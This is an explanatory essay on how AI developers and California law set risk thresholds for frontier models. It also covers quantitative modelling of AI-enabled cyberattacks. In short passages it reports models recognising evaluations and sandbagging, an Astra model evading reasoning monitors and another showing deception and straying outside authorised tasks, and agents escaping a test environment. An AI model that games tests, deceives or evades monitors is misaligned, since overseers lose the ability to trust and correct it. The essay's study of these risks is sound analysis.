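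That situation arose in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model could give significant help with biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore activated its stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include classifiers, separate AI models that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. They also include tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

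A company can justify this rule without knowing the probability of an attack. Suppose the safeguards cost $20 million a year and would halve the damage from an attack that would otherwise cost $100 billion. They are worth paying for if the annual chance of such an attack with the model's help is above 1 in 2,500. Nobody knows whether the true chance is higher or lower, but a company that cannot rule out that its model has a dangerous ability can hardly rule out a chance of that size. Wrongly omitting the safeguards would also cost far more than wrongly adopting them.

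Anthropic could also act quickly because it had designed a defence in depth before it knew which model would require it. Its plans, published in October 2024, set out four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a procedure for responding to new jailbreaks.

The episode also illustrates a weakness of self-imposed rules: a company can loosen them shortly before it has to meet them. Earlier the same month, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued, reasonably in the case of biological misuse, that the main danger was a jailbreak that gave many users access to an unguarded model, and that theft by a few employees would add little to the risk.

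### When ruling out gets harder

A capability threshold can sort models only while some of them clearly fall below it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. It had promised such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

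Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The new version describes what a developer should be able to argue, because Anthropic had found it too rigid to list the safeguards for each future level. At the lower biological threshold, for instance, a developer should be able to argue strongly that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Anthropic publishes its reasoning in a risk report every three to six months.

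The rewrite also changed what Anthropic promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that the first version committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current version presents the strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic cannot promise to follow alone. It commits Anthropic to delay only for AI able to automate AI research, and only if the company has a clear lead or if all its main competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. In other cases Anthropic can choose whether to pause.

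Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company stops, careless ones may continue without it. A single company cannot solve this problem, but Anthropic's approach means that the duties attached to a model can depend on what competitors are doing as well as on its abilities. A legal tier would at least apply to every company. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

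### Biology and the laboratory

According to the system card, the safety document published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of the company's two biological thresholds. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a more capable model, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests for such thresholds would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

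*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) provides a different kind of evidence, from a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Random assignment makes it unlikely that those who had a model's help were better at biology to begin with. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

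A model can do well in tests and still give a novice little help in a laboratory. Test questions include a description of the problem and require a written answer. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately enough to get useful advice, and then carry out the advice by hand. The novice may never think to ask about a problem that the model could have helped solve.

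A trial can also miss small gains at each step of a long procedure. If five steps must all succeed and each has a 50% chance of success, about 3% of people would finish. If a model raised the chance at each step to 60%, about 8% would finish, more than twice as many. Yet with 76 people in each group, about two would finish without the model and six with it, and a difference of four people could easily be due to chance. A finding of no significant difference therefore does not show that the model gave no help, especially if few people in either group succeed.

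The trial suggests that the danger from novices was still modest when Anthropic activated its safeguards in 2025. Anthropic had no such result to consult at the time, so the trial doesn't show that the decision was wrong. It also doesn't settle anything about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable. Trials take months to run and analyse, and companies release new models faster than that, so the best evidence about practical help will usually come from models that people have stopped using. The trial also has little bearing on the higher threshold, which concerns a team with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates.

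### Astra and the Critical threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI faced a decision similar to the 2025 one, this time over cyberattacks and before release. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. A model is Critical in this area if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

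OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computation needed to run monitored models. It was responding to the Astra results and to an incident in which its AI agents had escaped a test environment.

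The measures were much more burdensome than adding classifiers to a finished product, and OpenAI took them because of a doubt. The threshold prompted the company to act but was less useful for deciding what to do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had pointed out that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical capability. In August 2026 OpenAI was still moving work into more secure environments, which delayed many Astra workloads, and it promised to revise the framework. Anthropic had drawn up its main safeguards in 2024 before it needed them, whereas OpenAI had to work out much of its response when the model already existed.

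### Models that recognise tests

All of these decisions assume that a test reveals what a model can do. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform (known as sandbagging) or behave better than in ordinary use. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can always make the case against sabotage, because AI may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing".

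Passing a capability test is weaker evidence of safety if some dangerous models hide their abilities. Suppose there is a 50% chance before testing that a model has a dangerous ability, and that the test detects the ability in 90% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 9%. But if half of all dangerous models recognise the test and hide the ability, the test catches only 45% of dangerous models, and a pass leaves about a 35% chance of danger. The assessor sees a pass in both cases and may not know which applies.

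Failing a test is still informative. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI withheld the model because of how it behaved, which a threshold based on capability alone would not have covered.

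Companies increasingly want to combine the two kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, like those aviation and nuclear regulators use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. A safety case makes the reasoning easier to criticise, but if the model has manipulated the tests, even a well-structured argument will rest on bad evidence.

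### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compared the published frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, giving supporting quotations and reasons for each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

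| Part of risk management | Median score | Score if a company matched the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Governance has the highest achievable score, perhaps because companies can copy audit committees and risk officers from other industries. The lowest is for analysis, where they have less to copy.

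Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. A measurable tolerance might be at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. The frameworks mostly used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining how to measure them. Most companies also scored near zero on committing to look for risks that nobody had yet identified.

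The lack of numerical tolerances is partly excusable. A company could raise its score by stating a figure, but nobody could check whether the company had met it if the probability of an AI-assisted attack is impossible to estimate. Stelling and colleagues would also accept measurable conditions that are not numbers, which are more achievable. For example, a company could specify that outside experts must fail to bypass a safeguard within a set number of hours.

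Failing to look for unknown risks is harder to excuse, because looking for them requires no probabilities. A company can pay people to explore a new model without a checklist and report anything alarming. OpenAI's framework instead narrows the search in advance. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the framework covers a capability only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that this limits the framework to specific threats that someone has already named and can measure. These criteria keep the work manageable, but they exclude the hazards that are least understood.

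Stelling and colleagues scored only whether a commitment appeared in a company's written framework, not how good it was or whether the company followed it. Their benchmark came from earlier work led by one of the co-authors, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored the frameworks before Anthropic rewrote its own in 2026. Even so, they found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry.

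### A cap on perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that does not depend on naming a threat. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each word (strictly, each word or fragment of a word) before seeing it. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n words that actually came next, then

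perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better. Pachocki argues that progress in prediction underlies much of the progress in AI.

Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, based a proposal on this idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

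Unlike thresholds for named dangers, a general cap of this kind would also hold back abilities that nobody has thought to test. It may also stay useful for longer than the AI Act's compute threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR as saying that perplexity may not be exactly the right measure for pacing AI but is much better than computation alone, since much recent progress has come from using computation more efficiently. Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one of several measures.

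Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that capping it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Pachocki's score applies to a model after its initial training on text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to carry out long tasks. A company that had reached the cap could therefore leave the initial training unchanged and use reinforcement learning to make the model far more capable.

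In principle, the test would also be easy to game. Companies normally want good scores, but under a cap they would want to look worse. A company could train its model without the kind of text the test uses, and the model would predict that text badly while remaining just as able elsewhere.

Perplexity is also only loosely related to risk, since two models with the same score could differ greatly in how much they would help someone make a weapon, depending on their training data and safeguards. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on their post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.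 That is too harsh on the idea of a cap but fair about this version of it, because a limit without a number or an inspector would not yet stop anyone from training a model.

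## Attempts to put numbers on AI-enabled cyberattacks

Capability thresholds let a company act without estimating how much harm a model will do. But without that estimate, nobody can say how much harm a safeguard prevents or whether the remaining harm is acceptable. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's score on a capability test can inform a risk estimate but cannot replace one. In one arrangement it proposes, developers would build explicit risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

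Several research groups think it is possible to estimate, at least roughly, what attackers will do. Most of their work so far concerns cyberattacks.

### Why start with cybercrime

Criminals hack companies every day, and insurers, police forces and security firms record the losses. No comparable record exists for biological attacks. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry body, puts the median annual loss from a cybersecurity breach at nearly $3 million, up from $190,000 fifteen years earlier. The average loss among the worst tenth of incidents exceeds $28 million.

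Attackers are also easier to predict as a group than individually. Nobody can say which firm a particular gang will attack next week, but thousands of gangs seeking money may behave fairly regularly, much as burglars do across all the homes an insurer covers. Most attacks also pass through similar stages. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue called ATT&CK that sorts attackers' actions into 14 categories, such as gaining initial access, moving between machines and copying data out. An expert who cannot estimate the chance of a whole attack succeeding may still be able to estimate the chance of success at one stage.

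*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases of AI-enabled cyberattacks that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

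### Multiplying through an attack

Scenario-based estimation works out the expected harm from one representative kind of attack at a time. The modeller first chooses an attacker, a target and a method, such as a criminal gang that uses ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) against small firms. The next step is to split the attack into stages and estimate the chance of success at each, assuming the attacker has got through the stages before it. The modeller does this once for attackers without AI and again for attackers with AI of a stated ability. Then:

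annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × loss per success

Here p₁ to pₙ are the chances of success at the n stages. Since nobody knows the inputs exactly, the modeller gives each one a range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

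Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 gangs each make 100 attempts a year and that each success costs the victim $1 million. An attack must get through five stages. As with the laboratory steps in the earlier example, each stage has a 50% chance of success without AI and, the modeller thinks, a 60% chance with it. AI then raises the expected annual loss from $156 million to $389 million.

Suppose also that a regulator sets tiers by the loss that AI adds: low below $50 million a year, medium up to $500 million, and high above that. The tier then depends heavily on how accurate the 60% is:

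| Chance at each stage with AI | Attempts that succeed | Annual loss | Loss added by AI | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | $156 million | none | Low |
| 55% | 5.0% | $252 million | $95 million | Medium |
| 60% | 7.8% | $389 million | $233 million | Medium |
| 65% | 11.6% | $580 million | $424 million | Medium |
| 70% | 16.8% | $840 million | $684 million | High |

If the estimate is wrong by ten percentage points, the right tier could be any of the three. But the table assumes the same error at every stage, and independent errors would partly cancel. Suppose the true chance at each stage is equally likely to lie anywhere from 50% to 70%. If the stages vary independently, the added loss is between $110 million and $390 million in about 90% of simulations, which is entirely within the medium tier. If they rise and fall together, the same ranges give $16 million to $630 million, which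 covers all three tiers.

Errors are more likely to rise and fall together, because one judgement about the AI's ability affects every stage. Errors in the other inputs matter too. If the number of attempts and the loss per success were both twice the modeller's estimates, AI would add $930 million rather than $233 million, even if every stage were estimated perfectly.

### SaferAI's nine models

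The most detailed attempt is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI and its collaborators. It models nine kinds of attack, from phishing (deceptive messages) by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The others include data theft, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of infrastructure. All harm is expressed in dollars.

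Their model of ransomware against small firms shows where such numbers come from. They began with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from its makers, and assumed that about 200 were skilled gangs of ten or so people. They then assumed that 40% of these gangs attack firms of the relevant size, that 40% of those both steal and lock data, and that 29% of those break in through flaws in systems connected to the internet. That leaves about ten gangs. Three ways of estimating how many attacks a gang attempts each year gave 150, 350 and 400, and they settled on 200. With a 6.4% chance of success and a loss of about $0.8 million each time, the annual loss without AI is

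10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

Many of these inputs are guesses, but the result is roughly in line with an outside estimate. Scaled up to the whole ransomware trade, the model implies that criminals collect about $600 million a year in ransoms, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. The comparison is loose because it assumes that every criminal earns about the same, but it would probably have revealed an error by a factor of 100.

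To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI able to solve a given task. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had tried this for a single step of an attack on large corporations.

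Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part in a Delphi study, in which people make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. Each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, for the small-firm ransomware model alone. Because this process takes weeks or months, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts for the other eight models. They also ran it on the ransomware model for comparison, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

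The results suggest that the best AI of October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing, and that an AI able to solve every task in both benchmarks would raise them further. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging. Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the results for the more capable AI are probably closer to present conditions.

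In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, expected losses fell with the AI of 2025. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and small reductions in several factors multiplied into a large fall in the total. Part of the fall was an artefact, because the language model's ranges were often narrower than the original estimates and left out rare, very large values. If one attack in 100 costs $100 million and the rest cost $1 million each, the average is about $2 million, but leaving out the most expensive attack lowers it to $1 million.

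The ranges for the small-firm ransomware model, as estimated by the simulated experts, are very wide:

| With the best AI of October 2025 | Low (5th percentile) | High (95th percentile) | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 3.7 | 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 71 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.44% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million | $1.8 million | 7 |
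| Total annual loss | $8.8 million | $1.7 billion | 200 |

If tier boundaries were set at $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, this range would touch all four tiers. The range could be wider still if errors in the separate factors don't cancel in reality, as they mostly do in the simulation. Multiplying the four ratios above the total gives nearly 30,000, but the simulation gives 200 because few runs draw high values, or low values, for every factor. The researchers did allow for an expert being pessimistic about every factor, by drawing all the values in a run from one expert at a time.

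Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They publish the figures so that other experts can see where they disagree, and they think the models can already help rank risks.

### Two other methods

Jackson and colleagues start from the threshold and work back to the evidence it requires. They find that most company thresholds for cyberattacks are based on capability tests or narrow scenarios. Many also depend on undefined terms, such as Microsoft's "meaningful uplift" for attackers. Magic, a coding AI company, is unusual in having a numerical threshold, which includes cutting an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws at least tenfold.

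Their alternative uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show what depends on what. For phishing, one arrow might run from an AI model's writing skill to the share of people who click on a bad link, and another from the strength of email filters to that same share. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that feed into it. New evidence about one quantity can then be used to update the probabilities of the quantities connected to it.

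Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new model makes phishing much more effective. They put the chance that click rates will rise at 80% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. If click rates then rise, the chance that the model makes phishing much more effective becomes (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 67%.

SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but each follows one kind of attack from start to finish. Jackson and colleagues want a network that covers a wider system, including its defences, and produces a probability that could trigger an audit or a pause. For example, a rule might require a pause if a model had more than a 5% chance of adding $1 billion to annual losses.

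*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, acknowledges some limits of the method. The arrows cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. The tables also grow very fast as inputs are added. A quantity with ten yes-or-no inputs needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations, and experts would have to supply most of them.

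*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from probabilistic risk assessment, a method familiar in nuclear power and aerospace. The method breaks an accident into component events, gives each a probability and combines the probabilities. It works for a power grid because engineers know how often generators and circuit breakers fail. A neural network has no comparable parts, and Wisakanto and colleagues liken modelling one to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

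In this method, assessors therefore estimate probabilities in bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of giving exact figures. They go through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace how each could lead to harm, and work backwards from potential harms to the conditions that would allow them. They write down their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

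This approach is meant to find hazards that a modeller who picks nine familiar attacks would miss, but it is less precise. If an event has a likelihood between 1% and 10% and would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, its expected harm is anywhere from $1 million to $100 million. That range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure would, but as with a risk matrix, a small difference of opinion can move a hazard near the edge of a band into a different tier.

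### How far to trust the experts

All three methods depend on expert judgement where data are lacking. SaferAI's human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities was greater for more capable AI. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, and the researchers suspected that the expert had ignored that figure. Another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

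The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, and in some places the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times higher. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. That could mean they were right, but one language model played all five, so their estimates were hardly independent. It is also somewhat circular to ask AI how dangerous AI is, as the workshop paper points out, especially if models become better at recognising when people are evaluating them.

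The best-known study of expert forecasts in this area concerns pandemics. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people (*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports a median expert estimate of 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

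The experts expected models to match the virologists later than they actually did. The experts may have been right that the ability would raise the risk, but a regulator who built their timing into a tier would have planned to have safeguards ready too late. A rule that ties safeguards to the ability itself, as capability thresholds do, avoids that mistake as long as someone keeps testing for the ability.

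Nobody is likely to learn from experience whether 0.3% or 1.5% was the better estimate. Even if the true risk were 1.5% every year, there would be a 22% chance of a century without such an epidemic. But the difference matters a great deal. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, the expected toll would be 300 deaths a year at 0.3% and 1,500 at 1.5%, and an actual epidemic could be far worse.

Better evidence can at least bring experts' forecasts closer together. Active Site, which ran the laboratory trial of novices, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to collect forecasts of the trial's results. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk fell into a much narrower range once respondents had seen the results and each other's answers. The narrowing may partly reflect what respondents learned from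 the trial and partly a wish to agree with colleagues. A narrower range is more useful for choosing a tier only if it still contains the true value.

### Validation, coverage and adaptation

Flood models can be tested against records of past floods, but the workshop participants saw no equivalent for models of catastrophic AI misuse. Such events have not happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the models. Even for ordinary cybercrime, victims hide attacks and sources disagree about losses. As criminals adopt AI, it also becomes harder to establish a baseline of what they would have achieved without it.

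Modellers can still test parts of a model. A randomised trial could measure whether novices with AI complete one stage of an attack more often than novices without it, and the modeller could compare the result with the experts' estimate for that stage. Modellers can also vary each input to see how much the total changes. If doubling an input barely changes the total, an error of that size has little effect. A model can still leave out the attack that eventually does the most damage, even if it passes all these tests.

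This coverage problem makes the totals hard to interpret. If the nine scenarios cover only part of AI-enabled cybercrime, their sum is a lower bound on the total. A lower bound can justify putting a system in a high tier but not in a low one, since the missing scenarios might be the worst. The workshop participants knew of no objective standard for how many scenarios are enough. Murray and colleagues accept that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different approach.

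Attackers also respond to better odds by making more attempts, which the five-stage example above left out by holding the number of attempts fixed. Suppose an attempt costs a gang $5,000 and a success brings in $200,000. At the original success rate of 3.1%, the expected profit per attempt is about $1,250. At 7.8% it is about $10,550, more than eight times as much, so existing gangs would probably attack more often and new ones would appear. Defenders would respond too, perhaps by using AI to find and fix the flaws first.

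SaferAI's experts could allow for extra attackers in their estimates, but its models hold defences constant. A modeller could add the defenders' response, or simulate many attackers and defenders who react to each other. Either would require estimating more things that nobody has measured. Even ten inputs form 45 pairs, and any pair might be linked. It would be simpler to rebuild the models whenever a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack appears, but some workshop participants doubted that the field had the money and people to keep up.

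### Hidden estimates and open ones

The modellers' best reply to these objections is that people who refuse to estimate the risk still have to guess. A company that releases a model has judged, in effect, that the benefits outweigh the harm, and a legislature that sets a compute threshold has assumed something about how danger grows with computation. Nobody can correct those judgements if they stay hidden. SaferAI's model makes its assumptions explicit, so anyone who thinks that 50% of ransomware gangs attack small firms, rather than 40%, can change that number and see how the result changes.

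This is a good argument for building the models but a weaker one for basing tiers on them. An auditor can find a doubtful assumption in an open model but may not know the right value. A developer that wanted a lower tier could choose values from the bottom of each range and defend them all. When estimates run from $8.8 million to $1.7 billion, the choice of assumptions could decide the tier.

A regulator could guard against this by using the top of the range, and the workshop paper suggests that thresholds may need such cautious estimates. But with ranges this wide, most of the capable models might land in the highest tier, and the tiers would no longer separate more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. Touzet and colleagues offer a more workable compromise. In all five industries they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, regulators combine probabilistic estimates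 with fixed requirements that apply regardless of the estimate.

The models are better at comparing defences, because the most uncertain inputs cancel out. In the five-stage example, a measure that cuts the chance of success at one stage from 60% to 30% halves the total loss, whether that loss is $10 million or $1 billion. Two modellers who disagree a hundredfold about the total can therefore agree that this measure is better than one that cuts the loss by a tenth. Both could still be wrong if attackers find a way around the protected stage, so someone would have to keep checking how attackers respond after defenders adopt the measure.

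## California's frontier AI laws and the dispute over acting without probabilities

California's legislature has twice passed bills on catastrophic harm from frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. Both bills set their tiers by the size of the AI model, without any estimate of how likely the harm is, and leave the developer to assess how dangerous the model is. The bills became part of a wider dispute about whether governments should act on a danger that nobody can quantify.

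### SB 1047 and its veto

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the first bill as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and some models adapted from one. This compute threshold was ten times the EU's, so the ten thousand chips in the earlier example would take about 116 days to reach it, compared with twelve for the EU's.

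Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely and promptly, and write a safety protocol that included tests. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The strictest clause would have prohibited releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

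The bill put a dollar figure on some of these harms but left "unreasonable" to judgement. American courts often decide whether somebody should have taken a precaution by comparing its cost with the size of the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm. By this test, a developer that omitted a $10 million safeguard against a $1 billion harm acted unreasonably if the chance of the harm was above 1 in 100. SB 1047 could set its tier without a probability, but a court might therefore have needed one to decide whether a developer had broken the law.

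In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. Smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

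Newsom was right that size is an unreliable measure of danger, but the proposed alternative, regulating by setting and use, suits this hazard even less well. The EU AI Act takes that approach, and it works for recruitment software. But someone who wants help making a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot at home, which no list of high-risk settings would include. The possibility that small models are dangerous is also a reason to cover more models, and the veto left all of them uncovered.

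The demand for evidence is harder to dismiss. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But if a harm has never happened, the evidence has to come from tests, near misses and research inside the companies, and in 2024 the companies could keep most of it private. The legislature's next bill aimed to make them disclose it.

### What SB 53 requires

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops its training-cost test. It counts the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold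 by moving computation to a later stage.

Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, and revenue above $500 million |
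| Publishes with each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and of the part outside evaluators played |
| Publishes about its methods | Nothing required | A safety framework, which it must review every year |
| Sends to the state | Reports of critical safety incidents | The same, plus summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months |
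| Civil penalty | None specified | Up to $1 million per violation |

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An earlier draft set the threshold for deaths and serious injuries at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes information that is already public in a similar form and falls in share prices.

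This definition quantifies severity but describes likelihood only in words, which is sensible when severity is easier to estimate. But its details exclude a lot. If an AI agent stole $5,000 from each of 300,000 people, the total would be $1.5 billion, but a lawyer could argue that these were 300,000 separate incidents. A gang that used AI to carry out a $2 billion ransomware attack would fall outside the definition if its members directed the attack themselves. In SaferAI's nine models of cybercrime, AI usually helps human attackers in this way.

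SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it then applies, but the developer chooses both. The law does not specify how to assess a catastrophic risk or how much of it is acceptable, so two companies with equally dangerous models could set very different thresholds and both comply.

The law does require a large developer to follow its own framework, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. The developer can still change the framework, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard shortly before having to meet it. If the law had been in force then, the company could still have made the change, though it might have had to justify it publicly.

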